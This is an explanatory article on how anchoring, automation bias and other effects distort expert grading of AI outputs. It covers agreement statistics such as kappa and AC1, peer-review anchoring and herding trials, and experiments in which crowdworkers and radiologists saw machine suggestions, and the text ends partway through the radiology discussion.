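# Anchoring and other biases when experts grade AI outputs

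## Expert grades and how their agreement is measured

In expert grading, people with professional knowledge of a task score, label or compare an AI system's outputs. A physician might mark whether a chatbot told a user with chest pain to seek emergency care, and an accountant might choose the better of two spreadsheets. Researchers use expert graders when a task has no answer key or when many answers would be acceptable.

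Researchers use expert grades to measure the evaluated system, meaning the AI system that produced the outputs, and to check an LLM judge, a language model that grades in place of a person. They turn to LLM judges because expert time is expensive. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of real-world work tasks, experts took over an hour on average to make a single comparison. Its developers therefore also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. When expert grades are used to check a judge, they become the reference standard, the set of labels that a study treats as correct. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries on medical questions, used GPT-4.1 to apply 41,180 rubric criteria after comparing the model with 6,200 physician grades from HealthBench, OpenAI's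 benchmark of health conversations. Any bias in the physicians' grades would have raised the model's measured agreement if the model shared that bias, and lowered it otherwise.

Factors other than quality can affect an expert's grade. A grader who has already seen a verdict on an output may give a grade closer to that verdict than its value as evidence justifies, which psychologists call anchoring. Grades can also be affected by an output's position in a series (an order effect), its length, or a good overall impression that carries over to the scores on separate criteria (a halo effect). Researchers often defend a set of grades by showing that the graders agreed. How strongly agreement supports the grades depends on what goes into a grade and what the agreement figure measures.

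### Forms of grading

The simplest expert grade is a score on a scale. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists rated answers from ChatGPT and a specialised system called MIND for accuracy, completeness and safety, with 1 for "disagree", 2 for "unsure" and 3 for "agree". They knew that all the answers came from language models, but not which system had written each one. Blind grading involves hiding both the source of an answer and earlier verdicts, and hiding earlier verdicts is more important for anchoring.

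With a scale, each grader decides what "complete" means. A rubric replaces the single broad question with a list of narrow ones. In HealthBench, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each rubric entry has a criterion, a positive or negative point value, and a mark showing whether the response met the criterion. Graders still disagree on narrow questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 grades from 186 physicians on 34 such criteria and finds an overall disagreement rate of 22.5%.

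Graders can also choose between outputs. The *GDPval* experts saw a request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A strict grader and a lenient one can make the same choice, so differences in their standards matter less. The price is that a choice gives no absolute level, since the better of two poor memos still wins. (Which form tracks quality more closely is an empirical question, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares the two.)

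In confirm-or-correct review, the expert sees an existing verdict and accepts or changes it. This is quick, but the expert's grade is not blind. A study can get some of the benefit and still collect blind grades. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators with business school grading experience first wrote their own rubric for each case and scored the model's solution with it. They then saw the automated rubric and grade, assessed them, and compared them with their own. Because of this order, the automated output could not have shaped the annotators' first scores.

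### What a single grade contains

Suppose a cardiologist gives a chatbot's answer 3 out of 5. That score partly reflects the quality of the answer and partly her severity, which is her stable tendency to score lower or higher than other graders. She may also react to this answer in particular, perhaps because it recommends a drug she distrusts, while scoring other answers much as her colleagues do. The score can also depend on the occasion, such as what she graded just before, whether she was tired, and whether someone had told her the machine's verdict. The rest is random error, which would vary if she could grade the same answer again under identical conditions.

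Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, formalizes this division. It splits the variance of observed scores into components for the thing measured, the conditions of measurement (graders, occasions, tasks) and the interactions between them (*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, 2026). The relative sizes of these components limit how closely two graders can be expected to agree.

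Raters can differ widely in severity. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative proposals by teams working with and without AI, four raters gave the same submissions mean scores ranging from 3.05 to 5.36. Because every rater scored every submission, these differences cancelled out when the researchers compared teams. If different raters had scored different teams, a team could have come out ahead just because it had the most generous rater. Differences in severity can also be small. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked at pairs of trained human raters on a public collection of essays and found that their means differed by only 0.7–1.0% of the score range. On the same essays, the LLM judges were spread over 15–33% of the range.

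Bias is a shift in one direction, and severity is one example. The strictest of the four raters scored about 1.4 points below the level expected from the proposals themselves, and scoring more proposals would not have removed this gap.

Noise is scatter with no preferred direction. It is easiest to see in machines, which can repeat a judgement with no memory of the last one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites tests in which LLM judges regrading the same items repeated their own verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, the least random setting, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Averaging repeated judgements reduces this noise but leaves bias unchanged.

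Legitimate difference of opinion is harder to identify, since it can look like either. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 LLM responses to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists used the same calibrated rubric but still agreed poorly, and they agreed least on suicide and self-harm. Some gaps between them reached 1.69 points on a 5-point scale and were consistently in one direction. In interviews, each described a coherent clinical approach: one put safety first, another focused primarily on keeping the patient engaged, and the third gave weight to cultural context. At least one of them is biased if a correct score exists; otherwise, averaging their scores produces a compromise that none of them would defend.

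It is unclear how fixed such differences are. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety evaluation for mental health chatbots, reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among practising clinicians who rated simulated conversations with a structured rubric after calibration. This does not directly contradict the result from the three psychiatrists, because the items and instruments differ, and three psychiatrists are too few to show how common the split between clinical approaches is. A tight rubric can also produce agreement because its writers have already decided the contested question for everyone who uses it.

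### The statistics of agreement

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement in language research, covers more than a dozen measures. Five of them matter most for expert grades.

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same label. Its weakness is that graders can agree by chance. If two graders each label 90% of items "correct" at random, they will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items on average.

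Cohen's kappa subtracts that coincidence. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected from each grader's label frequencies alone,

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

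Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of graders, with missing grades, and with numerical scales on which small disagreements count less than large ones. Because alpha compares the scores themselves, it falls when some graders are stricter than others. In *Too Late to Prune*, alpha was close to zero, although the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35–0.55.

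Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement, one that shrinks as the labels become more lopsided.

The intraclass correlation (ICC), used for numerical scores, is the proportion of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The psychiatrists' ICCs ran from 0.087 to 0.295, so differences between the responses accounted for at most about 30% of the variance in their scores. Some versions of the ICC count it as disagreement when one grader is consistently harsher than another, and others ignore it, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they used.

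### A worked example: 45 scientists and 2,960 criticisms

A study from May 2026 shows how much these figures can differ on the same data. Its researchers collected the published human referee reports for 82 papers from Nature-family journals and had three AI systems (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) review the same manuscripts. They split all the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms, which 45 scientists from the papers' fields spent 469 hours grading. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then how significant the correct ones were, and then whether those with at least marginal significance had sufficient evidence. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist graded the criticisms independently, so 908 criticisms were graded twice.

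The graders could tell the human criticisms from the AI ones. They knew they were assessing both, the AI items followed a fixed format that the human items lacked, and the closing survey referred to the AI reviewers by labels such as "AI Reviewer 1". They had no training or calibration session.

The agreement on the two yes-or-no judgements was as follows. The last column comes from rearranging the kappa formula.

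| Judgement | Items | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Chance agreement implied by kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, human criticisms | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 | 83% |
| Correctness, AI criticisms | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 | 77% |
| Evidence, human criticisms | 353 | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 | 83% |
| Evidence, AI criticisms | 230 | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 | 92% |

For the first row, solving for Pe gives (Po − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.847 − 0.12) / 0.88 = 0.826. Two graders who assigned labels at random, using each label as often as the real graders did, would therefore have agreed on about 83% of the items. The real graders agreed on 84.7%, about 2 points more out of a possible 17, and that ratio is the kappa of 0.12.

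A chance agreement of 83% implies that the graders labeled about 90% of the human criticisms "correct", if both used that label equally often. AC1 estimates chance agreement for two labels as twice the product of their shares, here 2 × 0.904 × 0.096 = 0.17. Putting 0.17 into the same formula gives (0.847 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or roughly the 0.81 that the researchers report. The two coefficients differ only in their estimates of chance agreement, since the observed agreement is the same. On the verbal scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, the result with the 83% estimate is "slight" agreement and the AC1 result is "almost perfect".

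Statisticians have argued over which baseline is right. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises Gwet's objection that kappa's baseline rests on an unacceptable premise, treating every rating as if the grader had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is hard to reach by any measure when the items are very alike. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's warning that AC1 cannot simply replace kappa, because it changes the underlying model and so estimates a different quantity.

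The counts behind the coefficients are more informative than either coefficient. Assuming again that both scientists called the same share of criticisms correct, they both called about 470 of the 568 human criticisms correct, split on 87, and both called 11 incorrect. They therefore mostly agreed that the referees' criticisms were sound, but of the 98 that at least one scientist called incorrect, they agreed on only 11. The instructions may have contributed to this disagreement, since they told graders to choose "not correct" if there was any slight doubt, and people differ in how readily they doubt. The high AC1 gives some reassurance about using the labels to estimate the overall share of sound criticisms, but the low kappa is a reason for caution when using them to test whether an LLM judge can spot a bad one.

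The problem largely goes away when the labels are less lopsided. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, human raters and an automated grader each marked about 70% of the criteria as met. Chance agreement was 57.6%, observed agreement was 96.2%, and kappa was 0.91.

### Agreement and correctness

None of these coefficients measures whether the shared label is right. James draws the standard distinction between reliability, which is consistency among graders, and validity, which is whether they measure what they intend to measure, and notes that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while amplifying their shared biases. LLM judges can also be consistent but biased. Norman and colleagues ran 21 of them on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. One model, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position so strongly that the answer there won about 69% of the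 time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Its test-retest reliability was 0.992, close to perfect, so running it again would only have repeated the error.

People can share a bias in the same way, and the 45 scientists may have done so. Their kappa for correctness was 0.47 on the AI criticisms and 0.12 on the human ones. The AI systems may have made more obvious mistakes, which any specialist would catch. But the graders knew which criticisms came from a machine, and two scientists who expected machines to go wrong in the same places would also have marked the same items as incorrect. Either explanation could account for the higher kappa on the AI criticisms. Similarly, two graders who have both seen a prior verdict and lean towards it will agree with each other more often than two who have not seen it, whether or not the verdict was right.

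## What anchoring is and how to test for it

The standard definition of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, but they typically adjust too little, so their estimates are biased towards wherever they started. In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who had seen a 10 and 45 among those who had seen a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

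The starting value can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order, where the first few multiplications give a larger result. The correct answer is 40,320. Both experiments have counterparts in grading. An expert may know the score that a colleague or an LLM judge gave an output, or she may be regrading an output she scored last week. In either case she has a prior verdict, a judgement of the item that she knows before she grades.

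### Insufficient adjustment and selective recall

Chapman and Johnson (2000) point out in their review, *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, that "anchoring" can mean an experimental procedure, the result of that procedure, or the mental process behind the result. Psychologists largely agree about the result but still argue about the process.

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Quattrone and colleagues (1981) proposed that people stop soon after reaching the range of values they find plausible. Suppose a grader thinks anything from 5 to 7 out of 10 is a fair score for a legal memo. If she starts from a colleague's 9, she comes down to 7 and stops, and if she starts from a 2, she comes up to 5. Anchoring should then be strongest where the fair score is most uncertain, and Quattrone's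 group found larger effects on questions with a broad range of plausible answers. In another version of the explanation, adjustment takes effort, so a tired or distracted grader stops early.

The main alternative is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. A grader who asks herself whether the memo could deserve a 9 thinks of its strengths, which are still on her mind when she picks a score. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) found some evidence for this. Incriminating arguments came to participants' minds more readily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one.

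The two explanations suggest different remedies. Advice to adjust further might help a grader who stops too soon, but it would do little for one who never thought of the memo's faults. But neither explanation is well established. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports finding no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor. It also treats the selective recall account as refuted, citing Harris and colleagues (2019) and Bahník (2021). It adds that several findings about what strengthens or weakens anchoring have failed to replicate.

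According to Chapman and Johnson, an anchor affects people only if they pay attention to it, and it works best when it is on the same scale as the answer and measures the same thing. In one experiment, an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of its height much more than estimates of its width. A colleague's score on the same rubric meets all these conditions. Warnings did not help in the two studies that tried them, and most participants in one of those studies said the anchor had not influenced them when it had. Asking graders whether an earlier verdict swayed them is therefore a poor way to test for anchoring.

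### The anchoring index

The usual measure of the effect is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (mean answer after high anchor − mean answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1, or 100%, if people repeat the anchor. Calculated with medians instead of means, the index for the United Nations question is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 36%.

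Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) developed a standard procedure for measuring anchoring. A calibration group answers the questions without an anchor. The researchers then set a low and a high anchor at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers and give each new participant one of the two. They can also compare the new participants' answers with the calibration group's to see whether the high anchor shifts answers more than the low one, which they can't tell from the index alone.

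*The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions* (Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with Polish property professionals. Five experts valued a flat from a short description, at PLN 217,000 on average. Another 170 professionals read the same description with one added line proposing a price of either PLN 139,000 or PLN 295,000. Their mean valuations were PLN 195,882 and PLN 267,508, so the index is 71,626 / 156,000, or 46%. Relative to the five experts' average, the mean valuation moved 65% of the way towards the high price but only 27% of the way towards the low one. That asymmetry may not be real, because the baseline comes from only five people. Their valuations affect the index only through the choice of anchors.

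Kazak and colleagues also report that experience made no difference, but their analysis tests this only weakly. They pooled both versions and correlated years of experience with the valuation error, counting overvaluations as positive and undervaluations as negative. If experienced valuers had resisted both anchors, their errors would have been smaller in both directions, and the correlation could still have been near zero.

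### Estate agents, judges and doctors

In an older experiment, professionals had far more information than a short description. Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes how Northcraft and Neale (1987) let estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, spend twenty minutes in a house for sale. The agents had a ten-page packet with details of the house and of comparable sales nearby. The packets for a given house differed only in the listing price, which was one of four values. The experiment used two houses, one of which had an official appraisal of $135,000 that the agents did not see.

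| Listing price | Agents' mean appraisal |
|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 |

The index between the lowest and highest listing prices is 14,550 / 30,000, or 48.5%. Most of the increase came between the two lowest prices, where appraisals rose by $12,568. They rose by only $1,982 over the remaining $20,000. Only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports a later experiment of the same kind, in which the index was 67% for estate agents and 86% for students. This suggests that expertise gives some protection, but not much.

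These experiments share a weakness, which is that a listing price is evidence of a house's value. Sellers know things about their houses that visitors do not. An unusually low price may reflect a hidden defect, so an agent who took the price into account was not necessarily making a mistake.

Englich and colleagues removed this ambiguity in experiments on criminal sentencing. They told experienced legal professionals that a sentencing demand had been chosen at random, or had them determine it by throwing dice. The sentences still moved towards the demand, and expertise did not reduce the effect. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes related work in which judges with more than 15 years' experience gave sentences almost eight months longer after a high demand than after a low one. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie tested over 600 trial judges in three countries. The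 judges awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on damages, and a plaintiff's mention of an award on a "court TV" show also influenced them. The cases were hypothetical, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is in a real courtroom.

An anchor can shift a number without changing a decision. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found that irrelevant anchors had large effects on doctors' probability estimates but did not change their choice of treatment. Making the doctors accountable for their answers did not reduce the bias in the estimates. Their treatment choices may have stayed the same because a probability can change a lot without crossing the threshold for treatment. Similarly, a prior verdict could shift an expert's score out of 10 without changing her yes-or-no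 answer on a rubric criterion, unless the output was borderline on that criterion.

### How much weight a verdict deserves

A prior verdict from a competent source is evidence about an answer's quality. An expert who learns that a respected colleague scored an answer much lower than she did has reason to look again, and perhaps to lower her own score. Anchoring is only the part of the change in her score that exceeds what the verdict's reliability justifies.

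A weighted average makes this precise. Let x be the score the expert would give on her own evidence, v the prior verdict, and w the weight she gives it. Her grade is then

g = (1 − w)x + wv

Suppose that neither x nor v is biased, that their errors are independent, and that the errors have standard deviations σx and σv. The weight that makes the grade most accurate is

w* = σx² / (σx² + σv²)

and the anchoring is w − w*, when that difference is positive. If it is negative, the expert is making too little use of the verdict.

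Suppose the expert's own scores are typically off by 1 point on a 10-point scale and the prior verdict by 2 points. The justified weight on the verdict is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If her own evidence supports a 4 and the verdict is 8, she should give 4.8. If she gives 6, she has put a weight of 0.5 on the verdict. The extra 0.3 is anchoring, and it has added 1.2 points to the grade. But if the verdict were as reliable as her own judgement, the justified weight would be 0.5, and a grade of 6 would involve no anchoring.

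When researchers assign high and low verdicts at random, the average x is the same in both groups, so the anchoring index estimates w. That estimate includes the justified weight, w*, so the agents' 48.5% can't be read as 48.5% bias. When the anchor comes from a dice roll, w* is zero and the whole index is bias, which is why Chapman and Johnson concentrate on uninformative anchors. They also point out that participants may assume an experimenter would only mention a number if it was relevant, a problem that a visibly random number avoids.

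The justified weight is smaller when the two judgements share errors. If the errors in the example have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both judges rely on the same outdated textbook, w* falls from 0.2 to zero, so the noisier verdict adds no useful information. An expert's own earlier verdict on the same output is likely to share many errors with her current one, so she usually learns less from it than from an equally reliable verdict by someone else.

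Giving an earlier verdict some weight can distort a study even when the weight is justified. An expert should use every verdict she can get if the aim is to grade each output as accurately as possible. But when the study is meant to check an LLM judge, she should not see the judge's verdict, because her grade would no longer be independent of it. In the example, the correct weight of 0.2 shrinks the gap between her grade and the earlier verdict from 4 points to 3.2, which would make the judge look better.

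### Other reasons to stay close to a verdict

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, or to interpret evidence in its favour. Unlike anchoring, it requires a belief. The number on a wheel of fortune affects people's estimates even though nobody believes it is the answer. If the selective recall account is right, anchoring and confirmation bias overlap, because the anchor makes supporting evidence easier to recall. Researchers can look for confirmation bias by recording what graders examine, for example whether they open sources that might contradict a verdict.

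A grader who defers to authority follows a verdict because of the status of the person who gave it, and may privately think it wrong. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, people sometimes went along with a group's strikingly wrong judgement even when they clearly saw that it was wrong. To test for deference, a researcher can show all graders the same score but tell some that it came from a senior specialist and others that it came from a trainee. A difference between the groups cannot come from the number itself, but giving the specialist's score more weight might be rational, since specialists are usually more reliable.

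A grader may stick to an earlier verdict because she wants to appear consistent. If she has told colleagues that an answer is unsafe, she may be reluctant to call it safe an hour later, even after changing her mind. This reluctance should weaken if she can revise her grade in private, whereas anchoring can occur even when nobody else sees the grade.

### The reviewer anchoring trial

Peer review can be used to test whether experts anchor on their own first verdicts. At computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then revise their scores. Most scores do not change. At NeurIPS in 2016, only 9.8% of reviews did. Unchanged scores do not show anchoring, however, because the replies may have been weak.

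In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) designed a randomised trial in which some reviewers would score a flawed version of a paper, see the flaw corrected and revise their scores, while others would score only the correct version. A real conference cannot provide this comparison. Without anchoring, the first group's revised scores should have the same distribution as the second group's scores.

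The experiment had to meet four requirements. The correction had to improve the paper clearly and objectively, because otherwise a reviewer who did not raise her score might have found the correction unconvincing. The flaw had to be one that reviewers would not blame on the authors, since they might otherwise keep a low score to penalize carelessness. Both groups had to end up with the same paper, which ruled out replies tailored to each review. Finally, the participants could not know that the experiment was about revising scores.

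The researchers wrote a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. The control group saw the animation, in which the outcome measure rose from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The experimental group saw only the first frame, where it rose from 2.21 to 2.23. The researchers told everyone that the study was about the effect of new media on reviews, and the review form included a question about animated figures. Participants who had seen only the first frame answered "N/A". The experimenter, who was on a video call with them, said this was unexpected, secretly switched the web page to the working version and suggested reloading it. The participants then saw the stronger result and could revise their scores. The flaw looked like a technical fault, so participants had no reason to blame the paper's authors.

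The 108 participants, 54 in each group, were doctoral students or PhD holders with a recent publication in a computing field. Each reviewed the paper in a 30-minute session and gave it an Overall score from 1 to 10 and five category scores from 1 to 4. One category, Evaluation, covered how well the evidence supported the conclusions, the aspect that the frozen graph had changed. The researchers excluded nobody for guessing the study's purpose.

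They compared the groups with the Vargha-Delaney A, the probability that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen experimental score, with ties split evenly. A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to score higher. Anchoring would raise A above 0.5 in the revised comparison.

| | Overall (1–10) | Evaluation (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean initial score | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| Mean revised score | 5.91 | 2.39 |
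| Mean control score | 6.04 | 2.35 |
| A, initial against control (95% interval) | 0.59 (0.48–0.69) | 0.64 (0.54–0.73) |
| A, revised against control (95% interval) | 0.50 (0.40–0.61) | 0.49 (0.38–0.59) |

Neither revised comparison was significant (p = 0.61 for both), and Liu and colleagues concluded that they had found no evidence of anchoring.

This null result is compatible with both no anchoring and strong anchoring. On the Overall score, revision closed 0.39 of the 0.52 points between the initial and control means, or about 75% of the gap. Taken at face value, the remaining quarter would be a weight of 0.25 on the mistaken first score. But that estimate is very uncertain, because the interval for the revised comparison runs up to 0.61, which includes the 0.59 that the frozen graph initially produced. The frozen graph's initial effect on the Overall score was also weak (p = 0.058), which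 left little room to detect a failure to recover from it.

The Evaluation score is more informative. The graph clearly lowered it (p = 0.0096), and revision slightly more than closed the gap. The upper end of the revised interval, 0.59, is below the original effect of 0.64, so reviewers are unlikely to have stayed near their first scores. Partial anchoring remains possible, because an A of 0.59 would still be almost two thirds of the original effect, measured from 0.5.

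The number of unchanged scores alone would have suggested more stubbornness than the comparison with the control group does. Of the 54 reviewers in the experimental group, 39 left their Overall score as it was, and 28 changed no score at all. But judging by the control group, the average justified rise was only about half a point. Scores were whole numbers, so if people moved by one point at a time, about half of them should not have moved.

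The analysis departed from the preregistered plan, which specified a difference in mean Overall scores and did not include Evaluation. Liu and colleagues explain that the scale points were not necessarily evenly spaced and that the experiment directly targeted Evaluation. Both reasons are sensible, but their unplanned analysis of reviewers who reported low confidence is more informative. The 13 in the experimental group gave a mean revised score of 5.62, compared with 6.15 for the 13 in the control group, while confident reviewers averaged 6.00 in both groups. This fits the idea that anchoring grows with uncertainty, but the interval for the less confident reviewers, 0.42 to 0.83, is too wide to support a conclusion.

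The setting may also have made revision unusually easy. A technical fault gave the reviewers a blameless reason to change their minds, and no fellow reviewers were watching. But some of them did not know whether even the corrected result was impressive, which would have limited how far scores could move. The study also used only one paper.

### The herding trial

Another trial tested for herding, which means following what others do instead of acting on one's own information. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) asked whether the first person to speak in a discussion pulls the decision towards their opinion. They ran the experiment in the real review process of ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference, without telling the reviewers.

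The researchers chose 1,544 papers that seemed near the borderline and on which the reviewers had disagreed. For 755 papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Inviting both reviewers mattered because otherwise the choice of opener might also have changed who took part.

Reviewers did not always comply, but the intervention still led to more positive openers in the first group. When a reviewer opened the discussion, that reviewer's initial score averaged 4.03 out of 6 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second. Herding would have produced the opposite pattern, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.122). The 95% interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances in the first group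 to 1 point more, so any herding effect on acceptance was probably very small. Mean scores rose by 0.01 in both groups.

This null result is much more precise than the one from the anchoring trial, but it has some limitations. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, later classed only 30% of the papers as borderline, and the first speaker could hardly have changed the outcome for a paper certain to fail. Many reviewers also worked on several papers, so the outcomes were not fully independent, although a stricter analysis of 937 papers led to the same conclusion.

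The experiment varied only who spoke first. All the reviewers had already written their own reviews and could read the others before the discussion, so colleagues' scores could influence every group. The spread of scores within each paper shrank by about 0.2 points whoever opened. In an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), which Liu and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious colleagues. A colleague's score is evidence, so some of the movement may have been justified, but neither result shows how much. A study of medical care reviews by Hofer and colleagues (2000), which Stelmakh and colleagues discuss, gives a reason to doubt that such movement is justified. Discussion increased agreement between the two reviewers in a pair but not between reviewers from different pairs. If discussion had brought each pair closer to the correct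 answer, the pairs should also have moved closer to one another.

### From peer review to AI outputs

In peer review, as in expert grading of AI outputs, specialists judge long, complex work without an answer key, often giving separate scores for different qualities as well as an overall score. The two are most alike when an expert regrades an output after someone points out a fact she missed. The Evaluation result gives some reason to think that experts can then revise properly, at least when the correction is plain and nobody is at fault.

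Some grading of AI outputs is as slow as reviewing, such as the hour-long comparisons by the *GDPval* experts. But the 45 scientists who graded 2,960 criticisms spent less than ten minutes on each, and a grader working through hundreds of short items has less time to reconsider any one of them. If people adjust too little from an anchor partly because they don't put in enough effort, anchoring should be stronger when grading is fast.

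The order of events matters more. In both trials, reviewers had read the paper and committed to a score before anyone tried to influence them. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that attachment to those first opinions could have weakened herding. In confirm-or-correct review, the expert sees the verdict, often a machine's, before forming an opinion. Her position is closer to that of the estate agents, who knew the listing price as they walked through the house.

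## Grading after seeing a machine's verdict

Graders can see a machine's verdict in several ways. Annotation software can suggest labels, which the grader keeps or changes. An LLM judge's score can appear beside the output, often with the judge's reasons. The output can also be a verdict itself, such as a chatbot's diagnosis. Researchers can't hide the diagnosis from the expert who grades it, but they can ask her to write down her own first.

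### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support. It can cause commission errors, in which a grader follows wrong advice, for example by marking a correct drug dose as dangerous because the LLM judge flagged it. It can also cause omission errors, in which she misses a dangerous dose because the judge didn't flag it. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards, because an accepted verdict looks the same whether or not the grader checked it.

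Automation bias overlaps with anchoring, but it depends on trust in the machine and can affect where a grader looks as well as what score she gives. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by several radiology societies, describes the opposite bias, "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject information from an algorithm. If some graders trust the machine too much and others too little, their average grade may hardly change even though few of them are judging independently.

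Generative models may make automation bias more likely, because fluent, assured text can convey more confidence than its content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly.

### Suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect of suggested labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who made over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five crowdworkers read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal".

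A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or answers already highlighted on the form. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the crowdworkers also chose.

| Crowdworkers who had to choose the label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
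| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the highlighted answers, so the design of the form mattered. Saying that the suggestions came from an AI did little to discourage people from following them, since overlap by three-of-five majority was above 80% in all three forms.

The suggestions also changed GPT-4's measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the control group's majority labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when measured against the majority labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The suggestions would also have changed conclusions about the conversations. The control group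 applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while the people who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19.

Carelessness does not seem to explain this. The crowdworkers failed 11.6% of the questions that checked their understanding, with no significant difference between groups. But those questions had nearly unanimous answers, so they would have caught only people who had not understood the task at all. Crowdworkers who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers. They also spent longer on each excerpt, though they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

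It is less clear how much of the shift was anchoring. Agreement without suggestions was low to medium, and someone working through 20 labels can easily overlook one that applies, so a suggestion may have reminded people of labels they would have accepted as correct anyway. The experiment had no group that saw deliberately wrong suggestions, which would have shown how readily people accepted them. Whether people were anchored or reminded, the 0.79 is not an independent measure of GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4's output had influenced the answer key.

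The participants were crowdworkers, not experts. Schroeder and colleagues say crowdworkers may be particularly easy to influence and that people who know the subject might behave differently.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

Experiments in medicine have tested whether expertise protects people from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which established the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

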